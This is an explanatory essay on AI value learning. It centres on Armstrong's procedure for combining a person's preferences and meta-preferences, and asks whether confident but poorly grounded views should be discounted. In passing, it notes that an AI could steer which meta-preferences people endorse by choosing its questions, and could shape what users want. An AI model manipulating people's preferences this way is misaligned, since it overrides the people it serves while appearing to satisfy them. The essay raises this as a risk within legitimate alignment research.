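# Should an AI that learns human values discount confident but poorly grounded views about how those values should change?

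## How an AI could build a goal from a person's preferences

In value learning, an AI infers what people value from evidence about them, instead of having programmers write the values in by hand. A household assistant does this on a small scale when it notices which meals a family finishes and plans the next week's shopping to match. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) that coding values directly into an agent is very difficult, and that an agent could instead learn them from its programmers, other people or its surroundings.

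Some of the evidence concerns object-level preferences, which are preferences about the world or one's own life, such as wanting to spend time with friends or wanting a cigarette. People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences or about how those should change. The standard example is a smoker who wants to quit. Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, points out that "wanting to quit" could mean that she would take a pill that ended the habit, that she would feel and talk in certain ways about smoking, or that, if someone were training a very capable AI on her preferences, she would try to change its code so that it did not count smoking among the real ones.

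Most smokers who want to quit know a fair amount about smoking, but other meta-preferences are less well grounded. Suppose a man watches a few videos about self-discipline and becomes certain that a serious person outgrows the need for friends. He has never lived that way and has not thought about what it would be like. His new conviction conflicts with his enjoyment of his friends, so an AI that takes its goal from him needs some rule for how much each should count.

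Armstrong has proposed such a rule, but it is a research proposal and does not describe any product. Developers of current models mostly work from comparisons. According to Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), they train a model on preferences from people, or synthetic ones from language models, using ranking, reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation, which builds the preferences into the model more directly. As a typical comparison, Lambert asks in *Lecture 8* which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. The answer records what somebody preferred, but not what they think they ought to prefer. Kanwal and Tran make the related complaint that most approaches to alignment treat human preferences as fixed targets.

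### Collecting and weighing preferences

Armstrong set out his synthesis, the procedure that combines a person's conflicting preferences and meta-preferences into one goal, in a 2018 post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, and developed it in a research agenda published in June 2019. He wanted an "adequate" result rather than the one correct answer. The result should not be disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value or meta-value should have a strong influence on it unless the person's other values firmly oppose it. The second condition depends on how strong a value is, not on how well the person understands it.

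The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the approach as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a goal from what someone does. The AI does most of the inferring, but its builders have to supply the right assumptions. Armstrong insists on this because behaviour alone does not show what an irrational person wants. Someone who eats bacon every morning and regrets it every evening might prefer bacon and have a weak will, or might prefer to feel regret.

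The first step in Armstrong's agenda is to look for preferences inside a person's mental models, the pictures people form of how things are or might be. These preferences are small and partial, and each compares two situations that differ in only one respect. One of his examples is "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)", and another is not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. People have at most a few of these in mind at any moment, so the AI also has to consider what the person would say if asked short questions that avoid swaying the answer. Asking is especially delicate for meta-preferences. In an earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong assumed that people have only a noisy knowledge of their own meta-preferences, and warned that an AI could influence which ones they endorse by choosing what to ask.

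Next, each preference gets a weight, a number that sets how much it counts in the synthesis. Everyday choices give a rough idea of these weights. A woman who would skip a film, but not her sister's wedding, to see her friends gives friends more weight than films and less than the wedding. In the 2018 post, weights run from 0 to 100, and a value on which the person has no current opinion gets zero.

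The meaning of the weight is ambiguous in a way that matters for confident views. In 2018 Armstrong described it as how strongly a person accepts a statement such as "I want to keep slim". In the 2019 agenda it is the intensity of a preference. Being sure that a view is right is different from caring a great deal about it, but on the 2018 description both raise the weight. The man who is certain he should outgrow his friends would have that view weighted heavily partly because he is certain.

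In the third step, the AI combines the preferences by putting them on a common scale, multiplying each by its weight and adding them up. In Armstrong's example, somebody likes bacon but wants to be slim. The AI can tell that both preferences have positive weight because the person sometimes indulges but also feels ashamed and takes steps to avoid temptation. The sum then favours the compromise that best satisfies both. Armstrong thinks preferences are seldom so opposed that no compromise exists. For some preferences about what kind of person one is, he suggests using a smoothed minimum instead, so that plenty of one thing cannot easily make up for neglect of another. The result is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a single score. He chose this form because it is likely to stay stable if an AI modifies itself, and because it is easier to extend to new situations than a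 loose set of preferences.

### How meta-preferences change the weights

Meta-preferences come in at the fourth step. They raise or lower the weights of items already in the sum, rather than adding a new item as ordinary preferences do.

How far they do so depends on endorsement, a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly a meta-preference favours or opposes another preference. A wish to be more generous has a positive endorsement of the urge to give to a street collection. A wish to care less about status has a negative endorsement of wanting a grander job title. In words, the rule is to take the preference's own weight, add the meta-preference's weight multiplied by its endorsement, and stop at zero if the total would be negative. For one meta-preference *m* acting on one preference *p*:

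w\*(p) = max(0, w(p) + w(m)·e(m,p))

w(p) and w(m) are the starting weights, e(m,p) is the endorsement, and w\*(p) is the new weight of the preference. Suppose the man's enjoyment of his friends has a weight of 40, his conviction has a weight of 50, and its endorsement of that enjoyment is −0.8. The adjustment is 50 × −0.8 = −40, so the new weight is zero and the AI's goal no longer includes his enjoyment of his friends. If the conviction had a weight of only 20, the new weight of the enjoyment would be 24.

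The floor at zero keeps the AI from opposing something that a person only wants to stop caring about. Armstrong distinguishes not wanting to care about one's weight from wanting to be fat. Somebody who says "I'm not worried about my weight" gives the AI a reason to drop the goal of slimness, but no reason to start working against it. In the same way, the man's conviction can remove friendship from the goal without making the AI work against his friendships.

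The formula is a simplification. Real people have many meta-preferences, and some refer to each other, which risks circularity. In the 2018 post, Armstrong dealt with this by putting all the values in an order, letting each one adjust only those after it, and averaging the results over every possible order. With only two values, friendship falls to 0 if the man's conviction comes first and stays at 40 if friendship comes first. The average is 20, so the 2018 method halves the conviction's effect. In the 2019 agenda, each meta-preference instead refers only to preferences below it, and the AI first merges the meta-preferences into a combined one. The simple formula fits that later version better.

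Armstrong tested the later version in *Full toy model for preference learning*, which describes an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. Its strongest preference, for a cube to be in the right bin rather than the wrong one, has a weight of 20. It also has two minor preferences about objects on a conveyor belt, with weights of 2 and 1, and a meta-preference with a weight of 2 that only preferences involving the bins should matter. The formula subtracts 2 from the weight of each conveyor-belt preference and stops at 0, so both disappear. A meta-preference can therefore delete part of the goal if it weighs at least as much as the preference it opposes, even when other preferences are much stronger.

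The robot also gives slightly different answers when the same question is worded differently, and Armstrong considers a further meta-preference that would subtract this variation (the standard deviation) from each weight. This would discount inconsistent answers, but it would not lower the weights of someone who gives the same firm answer every time, however little they know.

### Protections already in the proposal

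In the 2018 post, Armstrong tried to account for error by replacing a value's current weight with its expected weight across futures in which the person has thought about the matter and the AI has not rigged the outcome. His example is someone who sees himself as highly disciplined and is determined to get slim, but who will predictably find it miserable and change his mind. That determination has a high current weight but a low expected weight. Similarly, if the man with the videos would miss his friends within a month, his conviction would get less weight. The result depends on which futures the AI includes, though, and Armstrong wrote that he had yet to work this out.

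The 2019 agenda relies more on a person's views at or around one moment. That makes the procedure harder to manipulate, but the person may be wrong at that moment about what he will want later. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* (2019), Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but believes today that he will still want apples. People can also be wrong about who they will want to be in ten years.

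Other protections cover mistakes of fact. In *Models of preferences in distant situations* (2019), a rich person says that if he were poor, he would have his personal accountant advise him on saving. Armstrong would discount this answer because it depends on a false picture of being poor. The agenda also gives less weight to preferences about extreme and unfamiliar situations, though Armstrong notes that the person might be extremely certain of them. This already slightly discounts confidence without experience. But the discount depends on the kind of situation, and a life without friends is not extreme in the way that conscious plants are.

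Many meta-preferences are conditional, as Armstrong observed in *Conditional meta-preferences* (2019). For example, someone may want to stop believing in a cause if putting it into practice leads to disaster. An AI that knows more than the person can check whether the condition holds. But Armstrong also mentions people who want to keep believing something despite strong evidence against it, and the AI's greater knowledge does not help correct that kind of preference.

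On Armstrong's account, the synthesis should filter out a person's factual errors, but it doesn't try to make them a better person. If they are selfish or bigoted, the resulting goal will be too.

### Wei Dai's objection

The problem of confident ignorance came up in March 2019, in the comments on a post in which Armstrong sketched a theory of human values. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory and AI safety, worried that the theory took a side in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. If moral realism is correct, and some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, a goal built from people's existing attitudes could miss the truth and lock in the mistake.

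Dai's more specific complaint was that Armstrong's scheme uses each person's own meta-preferences to help decide their final preferences. He said he would be less concerned if the subject were someone like the philosopher William MacAskill, but that many people have "seemingly terrible" meta-preferences. Even meta-preferences that are not terrible differ from person to person, and would probably lead people to different final values, which on a realist view cannot all be right. Dai thought some paternalism about how people reason might be needed to avoid a terrible outcome.

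Armstrong answered that in those cases he would give more weight to the preferences than to the meta-preferences. He added that avoiding "ignorant-yet-confident" meta-preferences was a separate issue, which he was writing up partly because of Dai's comment. No such write-up has turned up among his posts from March to June 2019.

His two remarks do not apply to the same people. A cruel man may have terrible meta-preferences and still fully understand what he wants to become. The man who wants to outgrow his friends is ignorant, but he threatens only himself. Giving less weight to all meta-preferences would affect both men, but also the smoker, whose wish to quit is the kind that meta-preferences are included in the synthesis to protect. Giving less weight to only the poorly grounded ones would spare her, provided the AI could tell which those were.

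Dai also doubted that even the good cases were easy. MacAskill presumably wants to find out his values by doing philosophy, so an AI that respected this wish would have to learn how to do philosophy. Armstrong thought the system would probably produce something more modest, a result that MacAskill could see the point of but would find ad hoc in parts. That is consistent with aiming for an adequate goal, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks there is a right answer that the system could miss.

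Charlie Steiner raised a more practical worry in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019). People often say things about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if carried out, so each extra layer of such reasoning made him trust the AI less. Armstrong's agenda contains a partial reply. A higher-level preference need not take priority, so a vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. This is true of vague wishes, but it does not help when the wish is firm.

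### One person's views and other people's

All of this concerns one person. The 2018 post sets aside conflicts between people as the easier case, and the 2019 agenda only mentions some options for resolving them, such as weighting everyone's utility functions on a plausible scale and adding them together.

An AI can therefore discount a view in two ways. A within-person discount gives one of a person's views less weight relative to their other preferences. If the AI discounts the man's conviction this way, his enjoyment of his friends counts for more and nobody else is affected. A between-person discount gives one person's views less weight relative to other people's when an AI combines several people's values. This is closer to giving someone less than a full vote, and it needs a different kind of justification.

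An AI that discounts one of a person's preferences can accidentally give that person less weight relative to other people. Suppose a town's AI has to weigh Ana's wish for quiet streets against Ben's wish for lively ones. Ben's wish has a weight of 100. Ana's has a weight of 40, but she also has a meta-preference with a weight of 60 that fully endorses it, so her total is also 100. If the AI halves her meta-preference because she knows little about the matter, her total falls to 70 and the AI favors Ben's wish. To discount the meta-preference only relative to Ana's other preferences, the AI would have to scale her total back up to 100 before comparing her with Ben.

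## What it means for a view about one's own values to be poorly grounded

To give a view less weight for being poorly grounded, an AI has to distinguish how well grounded the view is from how much the person cares about it and how sure they are that it is right. The three often go together, since people tend to think hardest about what matters to them, but a person can also care deeply about a poorly grounded view or be sure that it is right.

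How much a person cares about changing their values, how sure they are that they should, and how good their reasons are can all vary separately. A mother badly wants to worry less about her teenage son, but she is only half convinced that she should, because her worrying may be what keeps him out of trouble. Her brother is certain that he ought to like vegetables more, but it doesn't bother him that he doesn't. A nurse suspects that she should want promotion less. Her reasons are good, because she has watched the senior job wear out three colleagues with habits much like hers, but she would put her chance of being right at little better than even. A man who decided after a few videos that he should outgrow his friends is certain, but his reasons are poor.

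Grounding concerns only the reasons. It is also different from being right, since the nurse could be mistaken and the man could turn out to be one of the few people who thrive alone. A view about one's own values could be poorly grounded in any of four senses:

- It rests on a false belief.
- The person does not understand what the change would do to them.
- It would not survive reflection.
- Pressure, manipulation or a lack of options produced it.

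### Views that rest on a false belief

Suppose a woman wants to be less fond of her cat because she believes it causes her daughter's asthma. If the real cause is dust, she no longer has a reason to change, and an AI that knew about the dust could work out what she would want if she knew too. Similarly, under Armstrong's agenda, if someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI should count happiness and respect as the preferences, and should steer them away from the relationship if it would bring neither. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), however, leaves open whether an AI should help a person smoke if he does so only because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health.

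Errors are harder to remove when they are part of the thing the person wants. Armstrong, who is an atheist, gives the example of a believer who longs to be in heaven praising God. He suggests that religious readers imagine a god from some other religion, one they think is false. He does not throw the whole preference out. Instead he splits it into four things the believer probably cares about, and looks for mistakes in each:

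- **Humility.** Nothing is wrong with valuing this, so it stays.
- **Ecstasy.** The believer enjoys the feeling of praising God in a religious setting, and this stays too.
- **Gratitude.** If the believer feels grateful only to God, the AI should delete this part as an error. If he is also grateful to his parents and teachers, gratitude to God is one application of a perfectly good preference, and the general preference stays.
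- **Holiness.** This is too vague to keep or delete as it stands. It brings together rituals, spiritual experiences and a sense of transcendence, which the AI could separate further.

The word "holiness" may also have an appeal that the parts of holiness lack. Armstrong would mostly judge holiness by those parts, but would accept that the believer really does enjoy experiencing it.

The biggest mistake, in his view, is that the believer imagines himself in heaven as the person he is now and does not notice that the plan depends on his becoming someone else. Nobody alive could enjoy singing praises for more than a few hours, let alone for ever. To enjoy it, the believer would have to change so much that his sense of humour, his favourite films and most of the rest of his personality no longer mattered.

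Armstrong finds a similar flaw in a preference of his own. He longed for a world where people spontaneously help each other, but he assumed this would work as efficiently as markets do. Now that he sees it might not, he still mildly wants such a world, and the preference is no longer mistaken.

Splitting a preference in this way is different from discounting it. If the AI halved the weight of the believer's preference, it would halve the weight of his humility along with that of his mistake. Splitting avoids this, but it requires the AI to decide which beliefs are false, and a believer will not accept its decision about God the way he might accept a correction about dust.

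It also does nothing about bad values that involve no mistake. Armstrong's synthesis is meant to correct people who are mistaken rather than evil. Suppose a man wants his neighbours to suffer because he believes they poisoned his dog. If they didn't, the AI can correct his belief, but if he simply likes to see them suffer, it has no error to correct. Armstrong suggests that an AI might remove such preferences later, when it combines the values of several people. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper on alignment, goes further and rejects aggregated human preferences as the target. It proposes that AI should aim at competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, partly because even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. This objection applies even to preferences that people understand well.

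### Changes a person cannot picture beforehand

The believer's mistake about eternity is a mistake about himself, but a person can be in a similar position without holding any false belief, because some changes are hard to understand from the outside. L. A. Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) illustrates this with an offer from Dracula to make someone a vampire. Her friend has already accepted, loves his new life, and is sure that she would too, but says she can't understand why without becoming a vampire. He may be right, but the bite may also have changed what he wants. If so, his happiness is weak evidence about whether the change is good by her present standards.

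For Paul, an experience is transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without having it and also changes what they care about at a deep level. Tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses as an example, does only the first. Having a child often does both. Paul argues that people cannot decide whether to become parents by imagining what it would be like, because they do not yet know what it is like or what they would be like afterwards.

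This matters for meta-preferences because anyone who wants different preferences wants to become a somewhat different person. The man with the videos could read every study of loneliness and still not know what it would be like for him to live without friends.

Other philosophers think Paul overstates the problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out their objections. Harman argues that someone who helped bring up a much younger sibling already knows something of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that such a person has already had the transformative experience, so becoming a parent would not be transformative for them. Kind thinks the difference is one of degree, and that someone with a good imagination can work up from babysitting to imagining parenthood. Arpaly also blames poor imagination, and adds that people overrate their ability to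 imagine and so dismiss testimony that would have helped them. Her explanation fits confident ignorance best, because it describes people who stay ignorant when they could have learned from others.

It can also be reasonable to choose without knowing what something will be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what they saw. It makes sense to look. Paul replies that people who choose this way are not basing their choice on what the experience is like, which is how many people want to decide whether to have children. She adds that other people's ratings cannot replace one's own.

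A workable standard for how well people must understand a change they want has to depend on how large the change is and how close it is to things they already know. If an AI required them to know exactly what the change would be like, it would have to discount almost every ambitious wish, including wishes to have a child or emigrate. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and would like to value it slightly less. Giang understands this change fairly well, because he has a friend, Gail, who seems to him to get the balance right, and because he is quite witty himself and knows he could enjoy joking with people. The man with the videos wants a much larger change and has no friend who shows him what it would look like.

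This kind of ignorance does not automatically favour staying the same. As Paul points out, a person who turns down a new experience does not know what they are missing. Giang may understand a more frivolous life less well than his present one, but his preference for seriousness rests partly on the same ignorance. An AI that discounted only his wish to change would treat his current preferences as better informed than they are.

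### Views that would not survive reflection

A view may also be poorly grounded because the person would give it up after thinking it through. This idea has a counterpart in metaethics called idealising subjectivism. On this theory, something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after some process that improves their thinking, such as learning all the relevant facts, imagining them vividly and resolving contradictions. The improved self makes things valuable for the actual person by valuing them, rather than discovering that they are already valuable.

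The theory is attractive because it allows people to be mistaken about their values even if there are no moral facts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has called the theory something like his best guess, gives two examples. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject those feelings if she realised they came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice. Another person is inclined to buy a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save.

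*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies a modest version of the idea to AI training. When people's moral judgements change between sessions, a developer may want the AI to follow the change if those people were working out what they thought, and to ignore it if they had stopped considering all the information. The developer therefore has to know what caused the change.

Carlsmith came to doubt that the theory could provide an authoritative standard. One of his objections is that there may be no single answer to what a person would value after reflection (indeterminacy). The result could depend on the order in which they read books or met people. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call the novel brainwashing before reading it and say afterwards that it had opened his eyes. The theory must specify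 whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, and more information does not help to settle that.

A fully informed version of Carlsmith might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and might prefer a universe full of tiny mirrored machines for reasons the present Carlsmith could never follow. He sees no obvious way to tell whether this being has understood his values or no longer holds them.

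His other main objection is circularity. Someone has to choose the right way to reflect. If it is whatever way the person would choose after ideal reflection, the definition is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. People's approval of the process afterwards is not enough either, because thorough brainwashing could also produce it. The alternative is to use whatever way of reflecting the person favours now, but people are often torn about that as well, and those who are not could be wrong.

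This last difficulty is especially serious for meta-preferences, because a view about how to reflect is one of the views the AI is supposed to test. The man with the videos might insist that the only honest way to think about friendship is to spend a year alone in a cabin. If the AI followed his method, it would be relying on the conviction it was meant to check.

Still, Carlsmith thinks that different ways of reflecting may agree on a lot. He is fairly confident that hardly any plausible improved version of himself would want to spend its life eating bricks. So an AI could test a view against many kinds of reflection and call it poorly grounded if it failed nearly all of them. Betty's passion for her cause would probably fail. Many views about how to live would likely survive some kinds of reflection but not others, and such views would stay in dispute.

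### Views that come from pressure or a lack of options

Betty gives up her cause when she learns where her feelings came from. Some philosophers think the origin of a preference can count against it even if the person never finds out. The best-known examples are adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) takes the idea from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he could not have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. This is a problem for the view that all that matters is giving everyone what they want, since on that view keeping the grapes from him does no harm.

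In *Women and Human Development*, Martha Nussbaum describes talking with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local authorities and asked for water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum also reports a 1944 survey that the economist Amartya Sen has used, from an area near Calcutta the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In it, 45.6 percent of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although widows tended to be worse off for food and health care.

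Nussbaum thinks that Elster condemns too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave this up when she saw that she couldn't be. The change has the same structure as the fox's, but it did her no harm. Nussbaum says that distinguishing it from the women's acceptance of dirty water requires an account of what people have a right to, and nobody has a right to be a great singer. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* also argues that many preferences of this kind are fully rational and worth pursuing. The women in Andhra Pradesh may never have preferred dirty water. Perhaps they did not know that they could get anything better, in which case they needed information and had no distorted preference to correct.

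Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences undermine people's independence because they form covertly, so people cannot be aware of the true explanation for them. By contrast, someone who knows that her options are limited and deliberately learns to enjoy what she can have is shaping her own character. This suggests that an AI could check a view by telling the person where it came from and seeing whether they keep it.

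Most of these examples involve ordinary preferences, but Colburn discusses one from Marilyn Friedman in which the suspect view is a meta-preference. A woman grew up being taught to obey her husband. She strongly dislikes washing the dishes but also strongly wishes she did not have such disobedient feelings. In Armstrong's synthesis, the wish would lower the weight of the dislike. Friedman thinks the woman may be more in charge of her own life if she trusts the dislike and tries to change the wish.

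The pressure could come from an AI itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that developers who define success as satisfying the preferences people express cannot tell a system that respects its users from one that has shaped what they want.

### Four hard cases

The four senses agree in simple cases and conflict in others. The man with the videos is a simple case. He probably has false beliefs about serious people, does not understand the life he wants, and would change his mind, and he may have been listening to someone who was selling a course.

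A woman who has joined a strict religious community may want to care less about money and comfort. Whether her view rests on a false belief depends mainly on whether her religion is true, so an AI that applied this standard would have to take a side unless it checked only smaller claims, such as where the community's money goes. She may understand the change better than her critics do. De Cruz and Chan, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argue that religious conversion is transformative, and if so, she knows something about religious life that her unbelieving friends do not. But conversion may also have changed the standards by which she judges it, as in the vampire's case. Reflection might strengthen her view if she spent ten years with theologians and weaken it if she spent them with sceptics. It would probably be most useful for the AI to find out whether the community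 pressured her and whether she could leave.

A person can have a well-grounded view about how their values should change without knowing the relevant science. A man addicted to heroin may want to stop wanting it, though he left school at fifteen and could not explain what the drug does to his brain. He may also have false beliefs about how to quit, such as that withdrawal lasts only a day, but correcting them would not remove his wish to be free of the craving. He has lived both with and without heroin, so he understands the change better than most doctors do. His wish would probably survive almost any kind of reflection, and even if his sister nagged him into it, he knows that she did. His view is well grounded in every sense that matters, and an AI that discounted it because he lacks medical knowledge would be making a mistake.

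A teenager vows never to become like her parents and wants her values to stay exactly as they are. She does not know what adult life is like, and most people who make such vows eventually drop them. That does not show that the vow would fail on reflection, because growing older is not the same as reflecting. In a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, retold in the encyclopedia, a young Russian socialist will one day inherit a fortune. He expects wealth to destroy his ideals, and tells his wife to regard him as no longer existing if it does. When he changes his mind at fifty, that will not show that he was wrong at twenty-five. The teenager's vow is poorly grounded if she would drop it because of things she learned, but less clearly so if she would drop it because of financial pressures such as a mortgage.

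Finally, a woman wants to care less about her work because a wise friend told her that she should. She cannot give a reason of her own, but the friend has known her for twenty years and has usually been right about her. Paul would say that friends can describe what a change was like for them but not what it will be like for her, so she may not fully understand what she wants. It can still be sensible to trust the friend, just as it was sensible to look into the box that everyone enjoys. The man with the videos also took somebody's word, but her friend knows her and has a good record. An AI could check that even if neither she nor the man could explain their views very well.

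### If there are moral facts, and if there are none

What counts as poor grounding also depends on whether some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, the question that worried Wei Dai. If they are, a view about which values to have is partly a belief about those truths, and it is well grounded if the person's reasons are a good guide to them. A cruel man who knows all the ordinary facts, understands himself perfectly and would stay cruel after a century of reflection would then still be badly mistaken. But there is no agreed way to find the moral facts. Armstrong thinks that theories of this kind offer no effective method for finding them, and that it would be highly dangerous to build an AI on the assumption that one exists. Even if there are moral facts, they may not settle how serious Giang ought to be.

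If there are no moral facts, the cruel man is not ignorant of anything. An AI might have good reasons to restrain him to protect his neighbours, but it could not justify discounting his view by saying that he knew too little. Carlsmith concludes that information and reflection cannot settle everything, and that at some point people have to choose who to be. Someone who reaches that point and chooses confidently is not claiming to know anything, so the AI has no claim to check.

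Ordinary mistakes are mistakes whether or not there are moral facts. The woman is wrong about her cat, and the man with the videos is wrong about what his life would be like. Pressure from other people is harder to judge, because everyone's values come partly from others, and somebody has to decide which influences are acceptable. Nussbaum decides by asking what people have a right to. Jayamma, a woman she met, did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay, and never complained because she thought that was how things were. To call her acceptance poorly grounded, an AI would need a standard of fair treatment that did not come from her, and if there are no moral facts, that standard would have to come from other people's values.

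## The case for a discount, premise by premise

An AI that judges a meta-preference to be poorly grounded could respond by multiplying its weight by a number between 0 and 1. With this discount, g, the basic rule becomes:

w\*(p) = max(0, w(p) + g·w(m)·e(m,p))

This report adds g to Armstrong's proposal to show what a discount would do. The rule is the same as Armstrong's if g is 1, and the AI ignores the meta-preference if g is 0. A more poorly grounded meta-preference should get a lower g.

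Suppose a student called Leo three weeks ago joined a campaign to save a river and is now certain that he should care only about the cause. On a scale from 0 to 1, playing music has a weight of 0.6 for him, his old friends 0.8 and comfort 0.3. His new meta-preference, to care only about the cause, has a weight of 0.9 and an endorsement of −1 for each of those three.

| Preference | Starting weight | New weight if g = 1 | New weight if g = 0.5 |
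|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Old friends | 0.8 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Comfort | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Without a discount, the AI subtracts 0.9 from each weight and all three preferences vanish. With g at 0.5, it subtracts 0.45, so music and friends remain. Comfort vanishes either way, because the AI subtracts the same amount from small preferences as from large ones. For the same reason, friends go from weighing a third more than music to weighing more than twice as much.

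Even at half strength, Leo's conviction has a large effect. Suppose the river starts with a weight of 0.5 and the conviction fully endorses it. With g at 0.5, the conviction raises the river's share of the total weight of the four preferences from less than a quarter to about two thirds.

The argument for discounting views like Leo's has four premises and a conclusion:

1. One meta-preference can erase many ordinary preferences.
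2. Feeling certain tends to raise a meta-preference's weight.
3. Certainty is only a weak sign that a view is well grounded.
4. An AI can detect poor grounding, at least roughly.
5. So a discount on confident but poorly grounded meta-preferences serves people better by their own lights.

### How one view can erase many preferences

Leo's conviction weighs 0.9, while his preferences for music, friends and comfort together weigh 1.7. The conviction still wins because the rule has the AI subtract the full 0.9 from each preference in turn.

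A critic could say that the fault lies in the rule, not in Leo's ignorance. If the AI divided the 0.9 equally among the three preferences, it would subtract only 0.3 from each, leaving music at 0.3 and friends at 0.5. Nobody would have to ask how much Leo knew. But equal division would also hold back anyone who wanted a broad change, including a nun who has lived simply for thirty years and wants to care less about a dozen comforts. And it would not reduce the effect of a poorly grounded view about a single preference, such as the conviction of the man with the videos that he should outgrow his friends.

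Another objection is that few people want to care only about a cause no matter what happens. Leo's view may be conditional, like those in Armstrong's *Conditional meta-preferences*, and lapse if the campaign led to disaster. But the AI needs some standard for what counts as a disaster. If it has already removed Leo's friends from its goal, it will not count losing them as one. Some conditions are also poor safeguards. Armstrong mentions people who would want to drop a belief if most of their social group dropped it, but not in response to evidence. If Leo were like this, the AI would have to pay more attention to what his fellow campaigners believed than to what happened to the river.

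In *A theory of human values* (2019), Armstrong was happy to let a person's meta-preferences reduce most of their preferences to zero, but he was less sure about those that make up the person's identity. Leo's oldest friendships might fall into this group. For such preferences, Armstrong considered changing the level that counts as neutral, which would make the preference less important without deleting it.

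In a separate example, Armstrong said he was very reluctant to discard any preference entirely. A weak preference makes little difference to most decisions, and he thinks most AI catastrophes involve goals that are too simple. One reader replied that a small weight might not protect a preference at all. If every extra hour on the river is worth as much as the last, an AI that adds up weighted preferences will give all of Leo's time to the river and none to his friends, even though friends still have a weight of 0.35. Armstrong agreed that a smoothed minimum would handle this better than a sum. The problem is less serious when the first hours matter most, as they usually do with friends, so an evening a month might maintain most of Leo's friendships.

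### How certainty adds weight

As Armstrong described weights in 2018, certainty adds directly to them. One objection is that designers could use his 2019 description instead. If weight measured only how much Leo cares, his certainty would not add to it, and there would be less to discount.

That would be an improvement, but the AI would still have to infer how much Leo cares from what he says and does. People who are certain of a view and people who care a great deal about it both answer quickly, don't hedge, and turn down invitations that conflict with it. Unless the AI could tell the two apart, it would mistake part of Leo's certainty for caring.

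The 2019 agenda may also add to the effect. Armstrong suggests giving conditional preferences more weight if they fit a consistent story about who the person is or wants to be. Since joining the campaign, Leo has had a very consistent story, in which everything he does is for the river. His liking for a warm flat is not part of any story. This rule could give a recent convert's preferences more weight than those of someone who has spent years balancing several commitments.

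### What certainty is evidence of

Under the third premise, certainty can still be some evidence that a view is well grounded. The man who wanted to be free of heroin, for example, was certain and had excellent reasons. Psychological research is needed to determine how weak this evidence generally is, but the premise also faces a philosophical objection.

In the discussion under his post *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), Wei Dai mentions moral noncognitivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts. If this is true, Dai says, people cannot be wrong about their values. Leo's certainty would then not be mistaken, because his view would express an attitude, as a cheer does.

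But Leo's view also includes predictions, such as that he can live this way for years, and these can be wrong whether or not there are moral facts. He is also certain that he enjoys music, and he has played it since he was nine, but he has never lived without it. So his certainty is better evidence about the life he has had than about the life he wants.

### Whether an AI could detect poor grounding

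If the AI can find the mistake in someone's view, it doesn't need a discount, because it can correct the mistake directly, for example by breaking the preference into simpler parts as Armstrong does in *Being wrong in ethics*. If it cannot find a mistake, it seems to have no grounds for a discount. A defender of the discount has to show that there is a case between these two.

We often have reason to distrust someone's confidence without being able to identify a specific mistake. A driving instructor can distrust a seventeen-year-old's confidence on icy roads because he has never driven on ice, even if she doesn't know what he will do wrong. Similarly, an AI could know that Leo has no experience of the life he wants without knowing which of his expectations is false.

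Armstrong's agenda offers a precedent for this, since it penalizes preferences about extreme and unfamiliar situations, such as a world where plants are conscious. One reason is that people have no experience of such situations. Another is that ideas that go together in ordinary life may not go together in strange cases. For example, someone who happily mows the lawn has a view about plants, but a conscious plant might not be what they mean by "plant".

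The AI could get the same effect by keeping the weight and becoming less sure that the preference is genuine. Either way, Armstrong says, designers should remember that this caution is their own assumption, not the person's. He also suggests that the AI should slightly favour avoiding such situations, because any compromise it made in them might lose part of what the person values.

Designers would have to extend this penalty to cover Leo. Monks and revolutionaries have devoted their lives to one cause for centuries, so such a life is not extreme by human standards, only unfamiliar to Leo. The AI would therefore need to look at each person's experience, which is easier than judging their wisdom. It could start with a low g and raise it as Leo spent more time living the way he says he wants to.

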